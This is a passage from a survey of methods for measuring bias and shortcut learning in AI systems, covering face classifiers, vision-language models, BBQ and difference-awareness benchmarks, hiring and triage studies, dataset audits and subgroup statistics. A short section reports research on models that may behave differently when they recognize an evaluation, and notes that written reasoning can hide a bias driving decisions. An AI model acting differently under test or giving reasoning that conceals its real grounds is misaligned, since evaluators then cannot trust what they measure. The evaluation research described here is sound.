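2. Find the direction in the generator's internal space that changes each feature, and adjust the directions so that changing one feature disturbs the others as little as possible.
3. Produce 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
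4. Have people rate these faces too, and use a regression to separate the effects of the features on a classifier's errors.

The study's two gender classifiers, one of them trained on CelebA, both did worst on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs, as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on their errors, while apparent gender, hair length, age, make-up and facial hair all mattered. Adding more short-haired women and long-haired men to the training data might therefore help more than adding dark-skinned women in general.

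This result concerns the cause of the errors, which were still more common for dark-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs. The team did not test the commercial systems on the generated faces. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the approach to systems that check whether two pictures show the same person.

In newer vision-language models, differences between groups persist even when the photographs are matched. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 real photographs of people in six occupations and used an image editor to give each person ten different faces, covering five racial groups and two genders. The edits were meant to keep clothing, pose and background the same. Of the five models tested, those with usable answers placed men in higher salary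 brackets than women. Changing only the face could also change the salary a model recommended for the same biography, though the size and direction of the gap varied with the model and the occupation.

In another test, the models chose which of two versions of a person seemed to earn more. They tended to pick men, and often white men, but they had been instructed to approximate how people in society might judge, even if this reflected stereotypes, so their choices may show knowledge of a stereotype more than a tendency to apply it. The salary recommendations are better evidence of bias because the models were asked only for a figure.

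Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on their edited photographs with its answers on VisBias, an uncontrolled set. They measured how far the answers for each group differed from the overall pattern.

| Question and group | Uncontrolled photographs | Face-only edits |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, women | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Salary, men | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| Education, women | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Education, men | 7.0 | 0.8 |
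| Education, Black people | 2.5 | 4.9 |

Context seems to explain much of the gender difference in the uncontrolled set, but controlling context can also increase a measured difference, as in the last row. The two sets contain different people, so subtracting one column from the other does not give the exact effect of context.

Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, tested which visible cues most affect models' judgments of people. They generated 500 faces, made about 50 versions of each with one feature changed, and asked six models for 25 judgments, such as whether the person was trustworthy or wealthy. Age and body type affected the judgments about twice as much as ethnicity or gender. Of the edited features, clothing style caused the largest shifts, and about 15 features accounted for nearly 80% of the total change. But the clothing edits also replaced a head-and-shoulders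 portrait with a full-body picture, so some of their effect may come from the framing.

If men and women dress differently in real photographs, clothing could contribute much of the total effect of gender. A benchmark that gives everyone the same clothes removes that contribution.

### What generated and edited images add

Image generators learn from real photographs and can reproduce the correlations in them. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that their generator often added a beard when they lengthened a man's hair. It also tended to add earrings when they made a dark-skinned face look female, which could have made those women easier to classify. They had not asked people to rate earrings, so the regression could not correct for this. The generator also produced mostly white faces unless the team steered it towards others.

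Editing a real photograph avoids some of these problems but creates others. Because Chen and colleagues left the body unchanged, some pictures combined a woman's face with a man's body and clothes, or the reverse. The gender gap in the multiple-choice salary answers was 14.8% for these pictures and 11.2% when face and body matched, so the mismatch increased the gap but did not create it. Facial expression also changed in 12% of the edited pictures, but removing them had little effect on the judgments about whom a person would feel comfortable approaching.

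Image editors also make more mistakes on some groups than on others. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors on about a million images. The editors averaged 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, such as altering hair colour when asked to change only the hairstyle. They made more of these changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and to older people. One of the six, Nano Banana, also produced the edits in *StylisticBias*, where Kolli and colleagues checked 90% of the pictures by hand and judged 98% of those acceptable.

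If an image editor changes skin colour without being asked, a bias benchmark that uses its edits to compare occupations would also be comparing skin tones. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a cleaner or a doctor. None of the instructions mentioned race or skin colour, but 62% to 71% of each editor's pictures had lighter skin than the original. The figure was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people. These rates come from AI judges; human raters saw less lightening on average but also found a difference by race.

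Researchers can partly check for such problems by using a second generator. *VIGNETTE* (2025) repeated part of its bias test with pictures from Gemini instead of FLUX and found broadly similar patterns. A fault specific to one generator is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but generators trained on similar photographs could still share the same correlations. Seo and colleagues reduced unwanted changes in one editor, FLUX.2, by adding a description of the person's skin tone, hair and facial features to each instruction. On a five-point scale of racial change, the score fell by 1.48 points for Black people and by 0.06 for white people.

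## Questions about social groups: language models that abstain or treat every group alike

Because its author controls what the passage reveals, a written test can supply a correct answer, unlike a benchmark that asks whether someone in a photograph is selfish. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses 325 short templates about pairs of people to generate 58,492 multiple-choice questions for language models.

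### How BBQ works

Each template targets one harmful stereotype, in a category such as age, religion or physical appearance. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after their first maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. The ambiguous version gives no clue, so the correct answer is "unknown", which is always one of the three options. The disambiguated version adds a sentence that gives the answer, for instance that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing. Other versions swap the two children.

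Every passage also comes with the opposite question, here who is good at maths. A model might name the girl whatever the question, and only the pair of questions can show whether it links girls with being bad at maths. An answer counts as biased if it fits the stereotype, so "the girl" is biased for the first question and "the boy" for the second. The bias score for disambiguated questions is

2 × (biased answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1.

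The bias score runs from −100%, when every answer other than "unknown" goes against the stereotype, to 100%, when every one fits it. For ambiguous questions, Parrish and colleagues calculate the same score and multiply it by (1 − accuracy), because a stereotyped answer does more harm the more often it occurs.

### Three models with no measured bias

Suppose one model always answers "unknown", another picks an option at random, and a third reads the passage and answers correctly every time.

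| | Always "unknown" | Guesses at random | Reads the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias score, ambiguous | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias score, disambiguated | No answers to score | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, ambiguous | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Accuracy, disambiguated | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 50% | 33% | 100% |

The guesser's bias score is zero, because half of its answers about people fit the stereotype and 2 × ½ − 1 = 0. The reader also scores zero on disambiguated questions, because BBQ balances its passages so that the stereotype is right half the time. On ambiguous questions, the reader and the model that always abstains both have perfect accuracy, which gives a bias score of zero. On disambiguated questions, the formula gives zero divided by zero for the abstaining model, so whoever runs the test has to record a blank or a zero.

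Accuracy separates the three only if it is measured on both kinds of question, because the abstaining model gets every ambiguous question right. *HALF* (2025) reports bias scores for newer models on the ambiguous questions. Claude 4 averaged −3.3 and scored 0.0 in four categories, including race and gender identity, while a Llama model with one billion parameters averaged −22.6. Claude 4's scores are good, but a model that always abstained would have done better.

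A model that always named the stereotyped person would also have a bias score of zero, since half of its answers would count as biased and half as going against the stereotype. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not measure this kind of bias. The model's accuracy would be 0% on ambiguous questions and 50% on disambiguated ones. A model that followed the stereotype every time would have the same accuracy but a bias score of 100%, so neither measure can replace the other.

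When BBQ appeared, models abstained too little. They got at most 67.5% of the ambiguous questions right, and up to 77% of their errors fitted the stereotype. In one template about two students' rooms, the model UnifiedQA named the obese student 80% of the time when asked whose room was sloppy, and never the other student. When asked whose room was tidy, it named the other student 89% of the time and never the obese one. Even when the passage gave the answer, models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if that answer fitted the stereotype. Individual crowdworkers answered about 96% of the test questions correctly.

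Parrish and colleagues warned that a bias score near zero on their benchmark, BBQ, would not prove a model unbiased. BBQ has about 25 templates per category, all concerned with stereotypes in the English-speaking United States.

### Vacuous neutrality in small models

Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found real models that resemble the guesser. They tested nine models with 0.5 billion to about 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Nearly all the bias scores were within 15 points of zero, so every model looked acceptable by that measure.

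Competence varied far more. The three Qwen2.5 models had bias scores among the closest to zero, but their F1 scores were only about 16% on ambiguous questions and little better on disambiguated ones. Phi-3.5-mini scored over 90% on ambiguous questions, and Phi-4-mini scored over 95% on disambiguated ones. Llama-3.2-3B rarely chose "unknown", so it scored under 9% on ambiguous questions about age and nationality, but it scored over 80% once the passage gave the answer. Manduru and Domeniconi call a low bias score "vacuous neutrality" when it comes from guessing, always abstaining or following some other empty rule.

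They also counted which option each model chose. In the race and ethnicity category, with 6,880 questions, the counts were as follows:

| Model | Option A / B / C | Stereotyped group named, per naming of the other group | "Unknown" answers, as a share of the correct number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6,794 / 40 / 46 | 0.98 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 922 / 2,554 / 3,403 | 1.16 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,968 / 2,112 / 1,798 | 1.07 | 20% |
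| Phi-4-mini | 2,142 / 2,439 / 2,298 | 1.03 | 85% |
| Correct answers | 2,283 / 2,267 / 2,330 | 1.00 | 100% |

Qwen2.5-3B chose option A almost every time. Because the order of the options varied, it named the two groups about equally often and appeared to treat them alike. It also chose "unknown" 65% as often as it should have, but this means little because a model that ignored the questions would choose "unknown" a third of the time, or 67% as often as it should.

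Qwen2.5-3B's habit of nearly always picking option A gave a very different result in the disability category, where the model named the stereotyped person 1,077 times and the other person seven times. This could happen only if option A hardly ever named the other person, so the order of the options cannot have been well mixed in that category. The model's bias score still stayed near zero, as it would for any model that named the same person whatever the question.

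Further training also exposed the weakness of the bias score. Manduru and Domeniconi trained all nine models on common-sense questions that have definite answers. Afterwards, Phi-3.5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its F1 score on ambiguous questions fell from over 90% to between 6% and 21%, depending on the category. Yet its bias scores stayed within ten points of zero.

### When the right answer treats groups differently

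BBQ penalizes a model for naming a group without evidence. Other questions require a model to distinguish between groups. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both gets the law wrong.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group membership. They built eight tests of 2,000 questions each. Half the questions in each test require the model to distinguish between groups, and the other half require it to treat them alike.

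Four of the tests are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts about religion, employment, law or asylum. In one question, a shop bans head coverings, and the model must choose which one the shop may forbid a job applicant to wear. The correct answer is the baseball cap, not the hijab, because US employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice. The other four tests are normative, with answers that depend on values. They cover which of two assumptions or phrases would be more harmful, which groups should get extra help to enter an occupation, and who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

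The benchmark has two scores:

- DiffAware is the share of the "different treatment" questions that the model answers correctly.
- CtxtAware takes those correct answers and divides them by the same number plus the "equal treatment" questions on which the model singled out a group. It falls when a model draws distinctions where none belong.

Random guessing gives a score of one third on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always treated groups alike would have a DiffAware of 0. A model that always singled out the more disadvantaged group might reach a DiffAware of 1, but its CtxtAware would be 0.5.

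Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on BBQ and on Discrim-Eval, a benchmark of decisions about loans, jobs and similar matters, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but no higher DiffAware scores, so greater general capability did not seem to fix the problem.

The researchers then told three of the larger models to be unbiased, using four prompts from earlier work. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative tests but also on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation could switch to saying that neither sex was. The main exception was asylum, where the prompts may have discouraged models from denying both groups' claims. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware,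 which suggests that models had learned a general tendency to treat groups differently or alike more than they had learned when each is right.

### Is equal treatment a shortcut?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose that models can recognize relevant differences but replace the hard question with the easy rule of treating everyone the same. That would be a shortcut in the usual sense, because the rule works on most fairness questions but fails on those that call for a distinction.

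Their remedy splits the task in two:

1. The model reads two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one giving everyone equal basic liberties and the other allowing inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged. It then decides which applies to the question, answering "liberty" for equal treatment or "difference" for different treatment.
2. The model answers the original question with its own verdict in view.

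The researchers tried the two-stage method on ten models and the four normative tests, for 40 comparisons. It had the best DiffAware score in 28 of them, ahead of direct questioning, requests to reconsider, the two principles alone, and worked examples taken from the test itself.

DiffAware counts only half the questions, however. The test on extra help to enter an occupation shows what can happen to the rest:

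| Model | Questions labelled "difference" (correct: 50%) | DiffAware, direct / two-stage | Accuracy on all questions, direct / two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 67.5% | 11.8% / 79.1% | 55.2% / 71.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96.7% | 76.8% / 89.7% | 60.4% / 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 51.4% / 86.6% | 64.6% / 50.0% |

GLM-5.1 improved greatly. Qwen2.5-14B labeled every question as calling for different treatment, which replaced one blanket rule with another. Eight of the ten models gave the "difference" label to more than 96% of the questions in this test, and their overall accuracy was between 49% and 55%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say the shortcut moved from the second step to the first. On other tests, the method raised overall accuracy for all ten models on the questions adapted from BBQ and for eight on harmful phrases, but lowered it for seven on cultural appropriation.

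The published scores also raise doubts about whether models treat groups alike by default. Each test has equal numbers of "different treatment" and "equal treatment" questions, so overall accuracy is the average of the two halves. On the questions adapted from BBQ, Llama-3-8B, when asked directly, got 15.7% of the "different treatment" half right and 7.85% of the whole, so it got none of the "equal treatment" half right. The same calculation gives about 1% or less for five other models. A model that treated groups alike by default would have done well on that half. GPT-5.6-Luna, at 97%, and GLM-5.1, at 90%, fit the theory of an equal-treatment default much better. The shortcut seems to depend on the model and on the wording of the test.

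Zhang and colleagues looked for further evidence inside seven open models. They ran each question twice, once with the correct first-stage label and once with the opposite one, and noted which of the network's neurons responded most strongly to the change. They then switched off the 100 most responsive neurons in each layer:

| Neurons switched off | Average loss on "different treatment" questions | Average loss on "equal treatment" questions |
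|---|---|---|
| Those linked to the correct principle | 14.2 points | 20.4 points |
| The same number at random | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |

The neurons linked to equal treatment were also fewer and more often active together. In six of the seven models, they were the more active set on over 70% of questions asked directly. The researchers take these results as a sign that equal treatment is the easier rule for a network to apply.

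The losses show that these neurons affect the answers, but are weaker evidence of a shortcut. The researchers found the neurons by changing a label in the prompt and measured the losses against a model given the correct label, so part of what the neurons do may be to follow that label. On two of the four tests, models did about as well with the wrong label as with the right one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on those tests came from judging the question correctly in the first step.

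### Who decides when a difference counts

Zhang and colleagues left out the descriptive tests, such as questions about the draft law, because a model might fail them through ignorance of the facts. Their evidence for a shortcut therefore comes entirely from questions on which people disagree. For example, a model that answers that Black Americans need no extra help to enter an occupation where they are underrepresented has taken one side in a political dispute, and the benchmark marks it wrong. The prompt also supplies the principle that largely determines the expected answers.

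Wang, Phan and colleagues acknowledge this. They advise users to choose the tests whose values they share, and not to average across all eight. They offer Rawls's principle about the least advantaged as guidance, while noting that US law has recently moved towards ignoring group membership. In their defence, a benchmark that rewards identical treatment everywhere also rests on a value judgement, usually an unstated one. In Discrim-Eval, for example, a model's advice about whether to go on a date with someone counts as discrimination if it depends on that person's age or gender.

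The scores cannot show whether using the attribute is legitimate, just as they cannot for a patient's sex in diagnosing breast cancer. A low DiffAware score on the legal questions is good evidence of a fault in the model. On the affirmative action questions, a low score shows that the model's answers differ from those of the benchmark's makers. Calling that difference a shortcut requires first justifying the benchmark's answers.

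### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

A model that treats groups alike on a benchmark can still treat them differently in actual use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs, changed only the names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included an instruction to avoid bias. In the simple version of the test, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

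They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models reasoned before answering, but came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

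Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity in the company descriptions caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar preference for women in five models given Japanese CVs, and it persisted when the prompt included an instruction to disregard names and gender.

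Karvonen and Marks had more success with a change inside the model. They averaged the model's internal activations for each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction for race or gender. While the model read a CV, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. In symbols, if v is the activation, u the direction and b the midpoint, the new activation is

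v − (v·u − b)u.

This is a form of attribute removal without any retraining. It reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points everywhere, and usually to under one, including when the only sign of race in a CV was membership of a historically Black college's alumni group. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method needs access to a model's internals, so employers who rent a closed model cannot use it. The prompts also differed from real hiring, since most had no detailed job description.

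### Do models recognize the test?

One possible reason for the difference is that the simple prompts look like tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well leading models can tell that they are being evaluated, warns that a model that can tell may behave differently than it would in use. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, which greatly reduced the measured bias. That bias was the influence of a model's own values on its answers, so the result may not apply to bias between social groups. Without the added sentence, most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test.

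However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being tested.

Models may answer bias tests differently without recognizing that they are being tested. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) suggests that measured gender bias changes so easily with the prompt because common bias tests, unlike ordinary requests, may resemble particular examples in a model's training data. The paper compares this to a network that identifies waterbirds by the water in the background. A language model would similarly have learned to associate the layout of a bias test with careful answers. This would also explain the hiring results, although Karvonen and Marks did not test this explanation.

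The layout of the answer options also matters. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) lists ten interchangeable ways to display the options in a multiple-choice question and argues that choosing any one of them is arbitrary. It tests eight models on BBQ, Discrim-Eval and the difference-awareness questions without showing them the options, and has them give their reasons before their answers.

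### One changed word in an emergency room

Text suits tests of this kind better than photographs because a researcher can change one word and leave everything else identical. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, did this with 120 real emergency cases. Teams of five copies of a model discussed each patient and agreed on a triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The researchers tested 20 set-ups, combining five models with four patterns of communication, and ran each case with the patient described as Black and as white.

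In all 20 set-ups, the teams gave the Black version more urgent care on average, but comparing average accuracy did not reveal this. On the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the average error for the two versions differed by less than 0.05 of a level in every set-up. Before any discussion, changing the word altered between 6% and 11% of the models' answers, mostly in the same direction. For Llama, 99 changes made the Black version more urgent and 11 made the white version more urgent. Such infrequent changes have little effect on average error, especially when some of them bring the answer closer to the recorded level.

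The final gaps were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level, or a net shift of one level for two to seven patients in every hundred. The 20 set-ups also shared the same 120 cases, so their results are not independent. Still, 57 of the 60 runs (three per set-up) favoured the Black version, and the other three showed no gap. Even a bias towards more urgent triage can do harm, because it moves other patients down the queue for a reason unrelated to their condition.

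Wang, Wang and Yang then tried to remove the gap:

- Telling the model that wrote the final decision to be fair changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level.
- Deleting every word about race from that model's input did no better, because the other models' triage levels already reflected the patient's race.
- Asking every model to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 set-ups.
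- Giving the five models different versions of the patient, with different races or none, reduced the disagreement between those that saw a Black patient and those that saw a white one by 67% to 94% when all five could read one another's answers. When each could read only the previous one's answer, the disagreement grew in three of the five models.

Removing the race word before any model saw the case closed the gap completely, because the two versions were then identical. Accuracy hardly changed. In a real medical record, though, other details might still reveal a patient's race, as the college did on the CVs.

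## Building an evaluation that does not reward shortcuts

Wang, Wang and Yang could test their triage teams by changing one word because they already knew which cue to look for. With most datasets, an evaluator has to find the likely cues first.

### Audit the data before training a model

In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), present a method called G-AUDIT. It ranks the attributes recorded in a dataset by how likely a model is to use them as shortcuts. These can be facts about the patient, but also about the camera, the clinic or the year. Each attribute gets two scores:

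- Utility is how much the attribute tells about the label.
- Detectability is how well a network can read the attribute from the input.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y, H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H measures uncertainty in bits. In the original 80/20 benchmark, half of the people are ill, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing the subgroup reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the subgroup's utility is 0.28 bits. If half of each subgroup were ill, the utility would be zero. G-AUDIT also rescales utility so that attributes with different numbers of categories can be compared.

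To measure detectability in medical images, G-AUDIT works as follows:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts and set one aside.
2. Train networks on the other parts to predict the attribute from the image, one for ill patients and one for well patients.
3. Apply them to the part set aside, and repeat until every image has a prediction.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the predicted and actual attributes.

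An earlier version of the method shows why the second step separates ill patients from healthy ones. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) invented an attribute that had no effect on the images and assigned it more often to malignant skin lesions. A network still predicted the attribute much better than chance, because it could recognize malignancy. Once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the predictions contained no information about the attribute.

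They also planted real artefacts, such as image compression, in 36 combinations of type and strength. The method detected 32 of them, and the four it missed were so faint that they hardly affected the models. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage, which is why it makes sense to measure both utility and detectability.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

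| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the size of the picture scored highest on both measures together. Both can reveal which camera or clinic the picture came from, though neither can make a lesion malignant. The networks could still infer the original size after the researchers resized every picture to the same dimensions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes how such a link can arise. A cancer clinic and a general skin clinic use different cameras, and the cancer clinic often puts a ruler in the picture to track a tumour's growth.

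To estimate how much such a shortcut could reduce performance, Drenkow and colleagues planted an easily visible mark in the images and varied how useful it was for predicting the diagnosis. They trained a model on each version and tested it on images where the link between mark and diagnosis was fully reversed. When the mark was as useful as the year or image size, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This drop is an approximate upper limit for a perfectly visible cue, not a measured effect of the year or image size itself.

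Skin colour had a utility of zero, meaning it does not help a model guess the diagnosis in this dataset. That rules out a difference in prevalence as a source of shortcuts, but it does not show that a model recognizes cancer equally well on dark and light skin, or that doctors labelled both equally accurately. The result is also specific to this dataset. In the skin photographs that Pavlak and colleagues audited, skin type was the second most worrying attribute, after the source of the image.

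An attribute that seems unrelated to fairness can still affect subgroups. Drenkow and colleagues also audited 5,201 passages from medical records, in which models had to recognize stigmatizing language about patients. For two of the three kinds of language, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. But all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black. A model that used specialty as a shortcut could therefore treat subgroups differently without identifying anyone's race or sex.

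Test data need the same audit. If recent images show malignancy more often than older ones in both the training and test sets, a model that relies on the year will do well on the test. However, utility does not show which subgroup is ill more often. It is 0.28 bits when 80% of subgroup A and 20% of subgroup B are ill, and also when the percentages are reversed, although model S is right 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. The evaluator therefore also has to check the number of ill and healthy people in each subgroup.

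The audit can test only attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found the link between chest drains and collapsed lungs, but this requires a record of which patients had a drain. Attributes can also be informative only in combination. If an illness is common in older women and younger men, age and sex could each have zero utility even though together they predict the illness well.

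*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends a comparison that can catch such combinations. If speakers' age, gender and accent predict the label better than chance, an evaluator should compare the audio model with one that receives only those characteristics. On the 80/20 benchmark, the comparison model would be S, so 80% accuracy from an image model would be no evidence that it had detected any illness.

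Neither method can decide whether an attribute, such as a patient's age, belongs in the answer.

### Choose the test distribution

After the audit, the evaluator can resample the test data to change a suspicious correlation. Makar and D'Amour built six test sets this way, varying the correlation between sex and pneumonia. Resampling changes only how many people come from each combination of sex and pneumonia status, so the result follows from the accuracy within each combination.

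Suppose half of all people are ill. Let r be the share of ill people who belong to subgroup A, and also the share of well people who belong to B. Call ill people in A and well people in B the matching cells, because the subgroup predicts their label correctly when r is high. Then

accuracy = r × M + (1 − r) × N,

where M is the average accuracy of the two matching cells and N is the average of the other two. As r changes, accuracy moves along a straight line between N and M. In the table, model J uses both the illness and the subgroup, and is right 90% of the time in the matching cells and 60% in the others.

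| r | Model S | Model G | Model J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 75% | 88.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 75% | 66% |
| 5% | 5% | 75% | 61.5% |

When r is 50%, J and G have the same accuracy, so a balanced test set that reports only the average does not distinguish them. Their slopes differ, at 30 points for J and zero for G. The slope for S is 100 points. A steep line suggests that the model relies on the subgroup, but the line can also be steep because the illness is harder to see in one subgroup. The shortcut test can help to examine that possibility. A flat line does not guarantee fairness. A model that was always right in A but right only half the time in B would have a flat line, with M and N both equal to 75%.

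The four cell accuracies contain all the information in the line, and they also expose this last model. Measuring each cell once and publishing the results is therefore simpler, and it lets a hospital calculate the accuracy for its own mix of patients. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) uses test sets balanced by attribute within each label, which keeps the rare cells from being much smaller than the common ones.

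Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, show how much the choice of test data can matter. They trained networks on Stanford X-rays where sex and pneumonia matched 90% of the time. One method reweighted the training data to cancel this correlation, and another combined the reweighting with attribute removal. When the test data had the same correlation as the training data, reweighting alone had an AUROC of 0.86 and the combined method 0.85. When the test data had no correlation, the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.75. The team also ran a full sweep on pictures of gulls and warblers, plotting AUROC, which generally traces a curve because it compares pairs of people, or birds, from different cells.

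Resampling cannot show how a model performs with different labelling or on images unlike those in the test set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the images within CelebA's minority cell, blond men. One method that had done slightly better than the paper's own on the standard test lost about 35% of its worst-group accuracy. The test suits the paper's own method, which was designed for this kind of shift, but the drop still shows that a good score for blond men in one set of photographs may not hold in another.

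*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) uses a single dataset to estimate a model's performance under the worst shift of a given kind. That shift may be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives the example of a hospital that always orders a laboratory test for healthy patients and never for sick ones. To avoid such cases, it has the evaluator specify which relationships may change and how.

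To test whether a model is sensitive to new appearance or labelling, the evaluator needs data from new sites. The evaluator should compare results across sites cell by cell, to rule out differences in prevalence.

### Decide how many people each cell needs

Suppose a test set has 50 ill people in one subgroup and 500 in the other, and a model detects 80% of the ill in both. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its random error, is

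√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.059,

or about 6 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 12 points. A measured gap of 10 points would therefore be consistent with no gap at all.

Increasing the number of ill people in the larger subgroup from 500 to 5,000 barely helps, because the margin of error is still 11 percentage points. Increasing the number in the smaller subgroup from 50 to 500 instead reduces the margin to 5 points. Only ill people count towards a true-positive rate, so if 5% of the smaller subgroup are ill, finding 500 of them means collecting data on 10,000 people from that subgroup.

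Many benchmarks have small subgroups. In the clinical benchmark from *KAISEN* (2026), the median subgroup had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

Worst-group accuracy can also mislead because the lowest score is often low partly by chance. Suppose a benchmark has eight cells of 100 people each, and a model's true accuracy is 80% in every cell. The standard error in each cell is 4 points, and the lowest of the eight scores will on average be about 6 points below the true accuracy. This gap is about 4 points with four cells and about 7 with 16. A benchmark with more cells can therefore seem harder, or make a model seem less fair, even when the model works equally well in all of them.

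One remedy is to use half of the test data to find the cell with the lowest accuracy and the other half to measure that cell's accuracy. The resulting estimate is unbiased but has a larger margin of error.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst. For the variance, they give an exact correction:

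expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average squared standard error.

In the example with eight cells, the true variance is zero, but the measured variance averages 16 (4 squared). Subtracting 16 removes the bias.

Uncertainty intervals need a second correction. Evaluators often calculate them by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on many new samples drawn from the test data. The test data already contain random error, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. Even after correction for the error in the test data, the 95% intervals never included zero, but they included it over 99% of the time after the resampling error was also corrected.

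A model trained on Adult seemed to have different true-positive rates across racial groups and across age groups, but with the corrections, the intervals for these differences included zero. This does not prove that the rates were equal, since some of the groups were tiny.

Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, which would lower the threshold for each of these comparisons from 5% to 0.25%. The stricter threshold makes real gaps harder to detect, so limiting the number of comparisons helps.

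Some subgroups are too small for any test to detect unfair treatment. Suppose a model rejects 80% of all applicants and every one of the 13 applicants in a small subgroup. That result is not significant at the 5% level, because a model that treated the subgroup like everyone else would reject all of its members 5.5% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different subgroup sizes and rejection rates. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduced a gap of 0.15 in a subgroup and detected it in about 9% of runs with five people and 95% with 120. It recommends reporting the number of people, the interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected, and calling a subgroup below the limit unresolved rather than fair.

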